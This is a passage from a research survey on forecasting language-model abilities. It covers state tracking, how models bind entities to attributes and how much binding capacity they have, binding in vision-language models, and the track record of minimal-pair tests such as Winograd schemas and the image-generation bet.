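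Some versions of a test are easier than they look. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* increased the number of people from three to five and did not find the expected drop in scores. With more people, a random question is more often about two whose relative positions haven't changed, and a model can answer it from the opening sentence. The shell game has a similar weakness if only neighbouring cups trade places. With five cups in a row, a ball under an end cup stays put in three of the four possible swaps, so a player who always picks the starting cup is right 75% of the time after one random swap. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), which trains models on a five-cup game of this kind, therefore compares them with a guesser that knows the starting cup and the number of swaps, as well as with the 20% expected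 from random guessing.

### The curve across generations

The results suggest rapid progress but don't show whether it was steady or came in jumps. GPT-3.5 lost track of three objects after two or three swaps. GPT-4o followed ten swaps, and the frontier models of September 2026 apparently lasted for hundreds of updates on problems with more variables. But the study that tested GPT-4o stopped at ten swaps and had no models in common with the study of the 2026 models. Comparing scores across tests can even reverse the trend, since GPT-3.5 passed the boxes test in 2023 and GPT-6 Sol fell to chance on StateBench in 2026.

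This progress is also mostly in what models can do with written steps. There is less evidence on single passes, and the results are much weaker. Llama 3 70B was close to chance after three swaps in 2024, and Olmo 3, a smaller model from 2025, was at chance on StateBench's shortest swap problems. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the frontier results don't separate single passes from written steps.

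To plot a usable curve, researchers would need to test every generation of models on the same problems in the same formats, under the three conditions described earlier, and report the results as lengths. They can still do this for open models such as Pythia, Llama and Olmo. For commercial models, they can do it only if developers keep old versions available and the reasoning can be switched off.

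## Binding: how models do it and how much they can hold

To follow changes to a set of objects, a model first has to represent what belonged to what before the changes began. This is harder than it sounds. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same four features as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. If a network represented each picture by adding up one vector (a list of numbers) per feature, it couldn't tell them apart:

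red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

A network could avoid this by using a separate vector for every combination, so that "red cube" shares nothing with "red sphere". Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) call this a conjunctive code in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. The alternative is a compositional code, which uses the same vector for red in every red object. With 50 colours and 50 shapes, a compositional code needs only 100 vectors, compared with 2,500 for a conjunctive code. It also lets a network apply what it learns about red cubes to other red things, but the network then needs another way to record which features belong to the same object.

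### Binding identifiers

Language models do this partly by attaching a label to each pair, as Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, discovered. In their main task, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and has to name the city where Bob lives. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The model assigns each pair an abstract identifier in order of appearance, 0 for the first and 1 for the second.
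2. It stores identifier 0 with "Alice" and identifier 1 with "Bob".
3. It stores identifier 0 with "France" and identifier 1 with "Thailand".
4. When the question mentions Bob, it retrieves the country that has Bob's identifier.

The identifiers are vectors, and the model simply adds them to its representations of the words. For an entity e (such as Alice) and an attribute a (such as France) in pair k,

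entity representation = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute representation = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f carries the content and b the identifier.

Feng and Steinhardt changed a model's internal state, mostly using a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and observed how its answers changed. When they replaced the internal state at "France" with that at another country's name from a different text, the model answered as if Alice lived in that other country. When they changed the position information so that the two names appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed, so the model was not just matching each name to the nearest country.

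In the most direct test, they swapped only the identifiers. They estimated the difference between identifiers 0 and 1 by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to one representation and subtracted it from the other. The table shows how often the model's answers still agreed with the original text:

| Identifiers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
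| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both restores the right answers because the identifiers match again. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

Identifiers from one task also work in another. With three pairs, the researchers erased a task's identifiers, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added identifiers from a different task. Identifiers from a task about fruits raised accuracy to 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's own identifiers.

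The swaps worked more reliably in larger models, so this mechanism seems to improve with scale. Its capacity may still be limited. When the researchers moved two identifiers close together, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart and its accuracy fell to around 50%. Adding more pairs may also crowd the identifiers together, although these experiments used only two or three pairs. The researchers also found a question-answering task on which models bind in a different way, so the mechanism is not universal.

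### Several mechanisms at once

Order becomes a less reliable guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine it with two other methods. Suppose a model reads what four people love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea) and has to say what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the model's internal state at the last token of the second text into its run on the first, just before it retrieved the answer. The answer then depends on what kind of information the state carries:

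| Mechanism | Information in the copied state | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to later tokens. If the text is "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the model can't have stored "tea" at the "Tim" token, because "Tim" came first.

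All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour and often pointed to neighbouring groups. A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted a small Gemma model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

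A forecaster therefore can't assume that a test with three pairs measures the same thing as a test with 20. The mixture of mechanisms also changed when the researchers added 10,000 tokens of filler. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### Additions and removals

The facts in these experiments never change, but the boxes test includes operations that add, remove and move objects. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined what happens inside models during that test. The researchers first checked whether a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model keeps a running record of every box, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of a model's internal state. At the last token before the answer, a probe could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether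 an object was in the box being asked about, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object, regardless of which box was being asked about, stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing.

The model also seems to gather the relevant facts all at once, after the question appears. It didn't work through the changes in order from layer to layer. Small models trained on rearrangements, by contrast, combine updates over successive layers. The researchers suspect that the boxes test doesn't encourage combining updates this way because its operations name the objects.

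When the text adds an object to a box, the model uses much the same mechanism as for the boxes' initial contents. It uses some different attention components but passes the order information through the same part of its internal state.

The model handles removal more crudely, by tagging the removed object's word in a way that makes the object less likely to appear in any answer, whichever box the question is about. When the researchers erased the tag at that word, the object reappeared in the model's answers. Erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no such effect. The original test doesn't expose the problem because each object appears only once, so an object removed from one box isn't in any other.

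The researchers used this finding to predict three failures that the original test couldn't reveal, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often two models wrongly left the object out:

| What the text does | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Removes an object from one box, then asks about another box with an object of the same name | 56% | 27% |
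| Removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag fixed 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, but only 24% of CodeLlama's failures in the third, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can help predict behaviour. But the predictions were about models that already existed, and a forecaster who knew about the tag couldn't have used that knowledge to predict when later models would stop depending on it. The larger model's better results may not be due to its size, since the two models also differ in training.

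### How many bindings a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many entity-task pairs a model can track without mixing them up. Each trial lists K entities with a one-word task for each, sometimes adds irrelevant text, and then asks for the task of one entity. The researchers count whichever of 25 possible words the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so random guessing would be right 4% of the time.

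Models differ in how well they recall even a single pair, so the researchers measure how much of that ability remains as the list grows:

r(K) = (recall with K pairs − chance) / (recall with one pair − chance)

K50 is the number of pairs at which r falls to one half. For a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time, recall at K50 is 50%.

They measured full curves for 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. One model's K50 was beyond the range of the test. For the other 11, K50 grew with the number of parameters N roughly as

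K50 = c · N^0.82

with an R² of 0.73, so size accounted for about 73% of the variation. According to this formula, a model twice as large can hold about 1.8 times as many pairs, and one ten times as large about 6.6 times as many. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25. The 11 models come from only four families, and the researchers found the relationship after seeing the data, so it still needs a replication planned in advance.

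A broader comparison covered 29 usable models with up to 12 billion parameters. It used a coarser measure, k*, which is the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall falls below the same halfway point. Models with training recipes from before 2023 had a median k* of 3, and those with modern recipes a median of 16. "Recipe" here covers everything from the data to the architecture. Two families show the contrast:

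| Family | Parameters | k* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (older recipe) | 410 million, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 (modern recipe) | 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion | 3, 10, 24 (the highest measurable value), 16 |

Pythia's capacity hardly changed while its size grew 29-fold. If the formula held over that range, capacity would have grown about 16-fold. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't treat this as a contradiction, because the formula describes a finer measurement, K50, on models of up to 3 billion parameters. But the two measurements disagree more than a difference in precision would suggest. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, has a k* of 10 but a K50 of 38. GPT-2 models have a k* of 3 but did too poorly with a single pair to be included in the K50 measurement.

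The effect of the recipe is also less certain than the two medians suggest. Among the 11 models with full curves, the researchers detected no effect of recipe after accounting for size, though only three of those models were modern. The broader comparison also has exceptions, with the older OPT-6.7B reaching the maximum of 24 and the modern OLMoE reaching only 6. Post-training made no visible difference in OLMo 2, the one family where they could check it, which had a k* of 16 at all four stages.

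### Why the threshold is only a summary

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against reading a jump in k* from 3 to 16 as a sudden change in what models can do, because k* depends on a cutoff and so is open to the metric effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. The data from the broader comparison contain only the crossing points, so nobody can check the shape of the curves behind them.

The 12 full curves are more informative. The researchers describe them with

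r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K/K50)^β)

where a larger β means a steeper fall. Across the 11 models, β ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. Even at the steepest value, the number of pairs would have to grow about 11-fold for r to fall from 90% to 10%. The formula always produces a smooth curve, however, so the researchers point out that fitting it can't by itself rule out a sharper change.

K50 is also a poor guide to reliable performance. Suppose one model has a K50 of 40 and a β of 0.8, and another has a K50 of 20 and a β of 1.8. The first keeps 90% of its single-pair recall up to only two or three pairs, while the second does so up to almost six. No such reversal appeared in the study, but the models with a higher K50 did tend to have flatter curves.

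The test doesn't measure whether a model can recall several bindings at once, which many real tasks require. If a model recalls each of ten pairs 95% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right could be from 50% to 95%, depending on how often the errors occur together. With eight pairs, adding 256 tokens of irrelevant text reduced median recall from 54% to 20% in the eight models tested. How quickly a model's recall fell didn't follow its capacity ranking.

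What sets the limit is also unclear, so researchers understand the binding mechanism much better than its capacity. Overlap between the vectors for different entities, a plausible cause, hardly helped to predict which questions a model would get wrong once the researchers accounted for an item's position in the list.

### Binding in images

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, have a version of the same problem. Campbell and colleagues tested four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a task psychologists call visual search. The models always found a green circle among red circles, even when there were 50 of them. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts requires binding, because neither the colour nor the shape is unique. The models were about 90% accurate with five objects and much worse with more.

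Crowding alone didn't explain the errors. In another test, models describing scenes made more mistakes when objects shared features in a confusing way. For example, a model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle might report a yellow X. Splitting a picture into several images usually helped.

Campbell and colleagues argued that these errors are a sign of a compositional code, since a conjunctive code wouldn't mix up features. They expected that more training on scenes with many objects would fix the errors but hurt generalization, and that looking at objects one at a time would work better. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They trained one version to count objects directly and another to write down each object's coordinates first, both on images with at most ten objects. On images with 11 to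 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% at the larger counts, while the coordinate version still did well. Like the workarounds described earlier, writing down coordinates leaves the network's single-pass limit in place.

The internal causes resemble those in text. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use identifiers based on an object's location, and traced binding errors to failures of these identifiers. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied three open models and found more errors, or less confidence, when the vectors for two concepts overlapped more. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that small models trained from scratch can bind features in new combinations if their training data cover enough combinations.

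Newer models vary widely. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, tested three lightweight Google models without written reasoning. On the hardest searches in crowded images, they were wrong 40% to 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, compared weaker and stronger models on finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, where guessing gives 50%, they scored:

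| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering at once | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure is based on only 50 images, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. Some of the improvement is in the single pass, since Sonnet 4.6 scored 90% without reasoning. When the red T was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each additional letter, much as a person takes longer to search a bigger display. Opus 4.8 did just as well and typically used about five tokens in total. There may still be a limit at a higher number of letters, because 32 is not many compared with the maximum of 256 objects that Zhang and colleagues used.

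### What a forecaster can do with this

The curves for text suggest that binding capacity grows gradually, so a forecaster shouldn't expect a clear moment when models become able to bind. By the weakest-component argument, a capability that needs many bindings could still appear quite suddenly. To predict when, the forecaster would have to know how many bindings the capability needs, how reliable each must be and how much irrelevant text surrounds them.

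The forecaster would also need recent models to extrapolate from. Pythia's results suggest that binding barely improves with model size, but a Qwen2.5 model with a quarter of the largest Pythia's parameters reached the top of the scale. Developers can also train for binding directly. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a 5-million-parameter transformer on their task, and it learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. Their formula would predict 0.14 at that size, although they caution that the two numbers measure different things and that the formula doesn't apply to such small models.

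The largest gap is that Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't test whether models with a higher K50 are better at following changes, running programs or anything else beyond recall. In one earlier study they cite, training on artificial lists of keys and values improved models' answers to questions about several documents. But in another, scores on artificial retrieval tests didn't reliably predict performance on other tasks with long texts. Ravulapalli and Chadha propose checking whether recall at a fixed number of pairs predicts performance on new tasks better than model size does, including in model families left out of the fit. Without such a result, a forecaster can't say what a model with a K50 of 40 will be able to do that a model with a K50 of 20 can't.

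## What minimal-pair tests have predicted since 2016

Researchers have used minimal pairs since 2016 to document failures of neural networks. Later models have passed enough of these tests for a forecaster to check which broader abilities came with the improvement. Work on binding and state tracking has a shorter record, and no study of either has yet linked a model's score on a narrow test to what later models can do.

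### Subject–verb agreement

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is correct, but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will give "is" the higher probability. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested agreement in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network then standard for language modelling, by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the two forms of the verb. Random guessing would be right half the time.

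An LSTM trained only to predict the next word chose the wrong verb form in 6.8% of ordinary sentences, while a network can get as few as about 5% wrong using the nouns alone. In the hardest sentences, where several misleading nouns separated the subject from its verb, the LSTM did worse than chance. A Google model with a billion parameters was wrong 28.5% of the time after a single misleading noun, but a small LSTM trained to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural was wrong only 17.6% of the time after four of them. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough and that models needed direct training on grammar.

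By 2018 another team had contradicted this conclusion by reaching high accuracy in four languages with LSTMs trained only to predict the next word, as *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) recounts. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019), Goldberg expected Google's transformer BERT to do badly because it represents word order only through position markers, but it chose the right verb 96% to 97% of the time in sentences with one to four misleading nouns. BERT also saw the words after the verb, so the comparison with LSTMs isn't exact. On sentences whose content words had been swapped for random ones, which rules out most memorisation, two versions of BERT scored 80% and 83%, compared with 74% for an earlier LSTM.

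Linzen and colleagues also expected a network that mastered agreement to improve at other grammar that depends on sentence structure, such as pronouns, quantifiers ("fewer than six") and negative polarity items, which are words like "ever" that usually need a negative context. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) allows a rough check of this forecast. The benchmark has 67 types of sentence pair with 1,000 examples of each, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so chance is again 50%.

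| Type of grammar | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Which noun a pronoun can refer to | 73.5% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 51.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |

Accuracy on all four improved from the LSTM to GPT-2, as the forecast implied. GPT-2 was close to human accuracy on agreement but 7 to 15 points short on the other three, so agreement did come first. But we would expect the same results if models were getting better at everything and agreement was the easiest of the four.

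*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) provides evidence for that second reading. It reviews 337 articles and collects BLiMP scores from 25 of them. Models ranked in much the same order on each type of grammar, so a model's score on agreement mostly reflects how good it is at grammar overall. The best transformer matched or exceeded human performance in 7 of 11 categories, though models were generally weaker where grammar depends on meaning. Most of the research covers BERT and models like it, and the search ended in July 2025, so these scores do not describe the models of late 2026.

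Progress on such pairs also seems gradual. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark of minimal pairs in Quebec French, found that accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. It calls this an emergent capability, although the rise was steady rather than sudden.

### Winograd schemas and common sense

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that uses only the words the two sentences share will choose the same noun both times, so it will get one sentence right and the other wrong. Levesque and his colleagues expected that a program would need common sense to get both right.

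*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs came to solve the challenge. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. In 2018, systems based on BERT still did no better than always giving the most common answer. Scores on the standard set of 273 sentences then reached 72.5% in May 2019, with a system Kocijan had built, and 90.1% in November. Several of the challenge's creators co-wrote the paper, and they concede that solving it did not bring reliable common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that people would invent "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence.

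For forecasters, the Winograd scores were a false alarm, at least for the models of 2019 to 2022. Someone who treated Winograd schemas as the last obstacle to common sense would have expected models to have it by 2020. Today's models are far more capable, but so much else has improved since then that their progress is little evidence that the Winograd scores were predictive.

Part of the problem was the scoring. The challenge marked each sentence separately, although, as in the earlier example of the boxes, a guesser gets 50% of the sentences but only 25% of the pairs (half of a half). Scoring by pair also separates models that look identical when each sentence counts on its own:

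| Strategy | Score by sentence | Score by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first noun | 50% (if it is correct in one sentence of each pair) | 0% |
| Knows 60% of the pairs and guesses the rest | 80% | 70% |
| Knows 60% of the pairs and picks the first noun in the rest | 80% | 60% |

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rescored the language model RoBERTa, giving credit only when it got both sentences of a pair right. Its score on the Winograd sentences fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. The two figures imply that it almost never got both sentences wrong. When it failed a pair, it nearly always chose the same noun twice, which means the changed word had not affected its answer.

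The same researchers looked for leftover clues by deleting the two nouns, so that a sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Nobody should be able to tell what "it" means there, yet RoBERTa got 40% of the pairs right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. An earlier team had found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. For example, people often talk about repairing a roof but seldom about repairing a tree.

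WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems written by crowd workers, was meant to remove such clues. It had fewer of them, and RoBERTa scored 71.5% by sentence and 58.5% by pair. But WinoGrande also included 40,000 training examples, and models trained on them came close to human performance by 2021. When Elazar and colleagues tested models without that training and scored them by pair, every model performed at chance, so most of the apparent progress had come from practice on the test format.

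### Contrast sets and the cost of strict scoring

Minimal pairs can be made from existing tests. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts slightly edit questions from ten tests, usually so that the right answer changed. In one, an officer followed a normal career "once she was picked" as an astronaut, which the edited version changed to "before she was picked". A model that ignores the connecting word gets the order of events wrong in one of the two versions. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions, and the gap was especially large when they had to get every question in a group right. One person could produce roughly 1,000 items in about a week.

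Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one proves that a model lacks the ability in some cases, but passing doesn't prove that it has the ability, because nobody can write every possible edit.

Scoring a group as correct only if every answer in it is right also creates a threshold, as exact-match scoring does. If single-item accuracy rises from 60% to 90% and errors are independent, the score for pairs rises from 36% to 81% and the score for groups of five rises from 8% to 59%. Forecasters should therefore plot single-item accuracy as well.

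Winoground, a 2022 test of images and captions, shows how strict scoring can hide what a model is able to do. Each item has two pictures and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants, so a model has to represent which object plays which role. The model gives each pairing of picture and caption a similarity score. It passes only if the right caption scores higher for both pictures and the right picture scores higher for both captions. Random scores pass one time in six, according to *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025). Some well-known models do worse. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports pass rates of 8.75% for CLIP and 10.75% for the newer SigLIP 2.

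Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pairing with the higher total instead. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Picture B | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The right pairing totals 1.12 and the wrong one 1.05, so the model passes when scored by matching. It fails the original test because caption B scores higher with picture A than with picture B. A model that gives one picture high scores regardless of the caption will fail this way repeatedly, even if it has some grasp of word order.

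Under the new rule, GPT-4.1's score rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, above the human estimate of 85.5%, and a small SigLIP model's score rose from 10.25% to 67%. The gains are smaller than they look because the chance score also rose, from 17% to 50%. The human estimate also comes from the stricter test, on which GPT-4.1 was still about 16 points behind. Whether models had solved Winoground in 2025 therefore depends on the metric.

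### The reversal curse

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse, in which a language model that learns "A is B" during training often can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The two questions test the same fact and differ only in direction.

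The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem lay in how they recalled what they had learned in training. A forecaster would have been wrong to treat this as a general inability to reason backwards. The problem would also have done little to limit performance on real tasks in which the model can look the fact up.

### A horse riding an astronaut

In 2022, the standard demonstration of image generators was a picture of an astronaut riding a horse. In *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Google's Imagen failed when the two nouns were swapped. A model can draw the usual scene by knowing which of the two normally rides the other, and the reversed prompt removes that shortcut.

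A Google researcher then got Imagen to produce the picture by rewording the request. Marcus argued that this made the failure more revealing, because the system could draw the scene but couldn't connect the original sentence to it. *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) tested OpenAI's image generator more systematically, on eight grammatical phenomena including word order, passives and negation.

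The failure lasted for years. Marcus's *It's like déjà vu all over again* describes a later retest in which Google's Gemini succeeded only after repeated rewording of the prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image model matches Google's Nano Banana Pro* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o image model also failed, but that GPT-Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro both drew the horse on top. These two models came out in the last weeks of 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025). However, The Decoder's prompt explained at some length and in capital letters who was riding whom, so the models had little need to infer this from grammar.

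By April 2026, a plain sentence was enough to get ChatGPT Images 2.0 to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026) posted a picture from the model in which the astronaut was also riding a pelican, which was riding a bicycle. The prompt stated each relation once.

### The bet on image generators

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made one of the few dated public forecasts about binding. In June 2022 he wrote that he expected such problems to go away within months. A reader called Vitor replied that solving them would take something close to full human intelligence, and they bet $100. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts and make ten pictures for each:

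- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut holding a fox, with lipstick on the fox
- pixel art of a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

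Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Imagen had passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, showed the pictures to ten of its workers. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly on whether the object behind the llama was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

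| Date | System | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (3 by Alexander's first count) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Forecasters who followed the bet were too optimistic about its timing. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the question resolved No. In his January 2024 evaluation, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen, who ran Surge AI, still expected a win by 2025. He was right, but Alexander's first guess of a few months was wrong by more than two years. Vitor's estimate of the problem's difficulty was much further off.

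The judging was open to dispute. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Imagen 3 four passes, while Alexander gave it three. Even in the final round, Gwern called the basketball red only after allowing for a yellow tint.

The terms were also lenient. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65% chance of at least one good picture in ten attempts per prompt, and a 77% chance of passing three prompts or more. Vitor acknowledged in a comment on Marcus's blog that counting the best of ten made the task too easy. Scoring by pair is too strict, because it gives no credit for partial success. DALL-E 2 had often put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox, so a better test would have asked for lipstick on the fox in one prompt and on the astronaut in another, and reported how often the model got both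 right.

The leniency probably matters less for the last result, because GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. But it made mistakes when Alexander gave it a harder prompt with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet and then asked the same model for five unusual characters in a row, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four consecutive times. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

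Alexander's winning forecast was about prompts with two or three relations each. Models could handle more relations than before but still had a limit, much as binding capacity in language models has grown gradually. Counting how many relations a model can draw before it makes a mistake would have given forecasters a better curve than testing five fixed prompts.

### Contamination, targeted fixes and wording

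Published test items can end up in training data, which is called contamination. It has affected minimal pairs since at least 2020. Elazar and colleagues note that GPT-3's training text included some of the Winograd questions. Marcus also raised contamination as an objection to Alexander's prompts, which had been public for three years.

Developers can also fix a published weakness on purpose, by adding training examples of the same type. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander observed that later models had quickly overcome most of the failures on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus replied that better answers to particular questions did not mean developers had solved the underlying problem.

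Kaj Sotala took that reply to its conclusion in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025). He described a sliding-tile puzzle in which Claude 3.7, o3-mini and other models made illegal moves or lost track of pieces, along with failures on other simple tasks. He argued that these failures were strong evidence against the models' general intelligence, because models that could do so much else should have managed such tasks without special training. But he added that if later models passed all of his examples, he would count that as "zero evidence" of progress towards general intelligence, because they might have passed only because developers had trained them on the published examples.

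Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model can generalise if developers have trained for that test. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 10% chance of having the relevant ability to generalise. If 95% of models with that ability pass an unfamiliar test, and 20% of those without it also pass, a pass raises the estimate to about 35%. If developers then train for the test and 95% of both groups pass, a pass leaves the estimate at 10%.

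Evaluators usually guard against memorised answers by generating fresh pairs. Warstadt and colleagues built BLiMP from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, so a program can produce new sentences that no model has seen. But a model can still have been trained on the format, as RoBERTa was with WinoGrande. Strong evidence of generalisation therefore also requires new kinds of item, which are slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original Winograd schemas, managed about three an hour. He also kept a set of 60 unpublished. Willison (2024) quotes a related suggestion to keep an "impossibility list" of things AI can almost do and retest it on every new model, though such a list is more useful if it stays private.

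Sotala's argument is weaker for narrower forecasts. Someone worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can track variables through a real program, regardless of how it learned to. A targeted fix matters if it also helps the model do this in real programs, which an evaluator can test.

Prompt wording is a separate source of error. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) gave GPT-4o BLiMP sentences with negative polarity items and asked which was acceptable. Accuracy was 73.3% with an ordinary prompt and 98.7% when the prompt included an explanation of the grammar. An evaluator who saw only the first result would have reported a limit that the explanation could remove. State-tracking scores also change with the format of the problem.

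Tests also become less useful as scores approach 100%. BERT scored 97% on agreement in 2019, so that test could measure almost no further improvement in later models. This is hard to avoid with a fixed set of pairs, but a test whose items can be made longer, like the chain of riders on Willison's bicycle, stays useful for more generations of models.

### How long the failures lasted

For several of these tests, about three years passed between a well-known failure and a clear pass. That is a useful base rate for a forecaster who reads about a new one, although it comes from a handful of famous cases and depends on when people happened to retest. The Winograd challenge took nine years if the count starts from Levesque's proposal. The dates of the passes were somewhat predictable, but what each pass would lead to was much harder to foresee:

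| Test | Year failed | Year passed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 2016 | 2018–2019 | Other grammar also improved, some of it more slowly |
| Winograd schemas | 2016–2018 | 2019 | No reliable common sense by 2022, according to the test's creators |
| WinoGrande | 2021 (RoBERTa, 58.5% by pair) | About 2021, by models trained on it and scored by sentence | Little evidence of common sense beyond the test |
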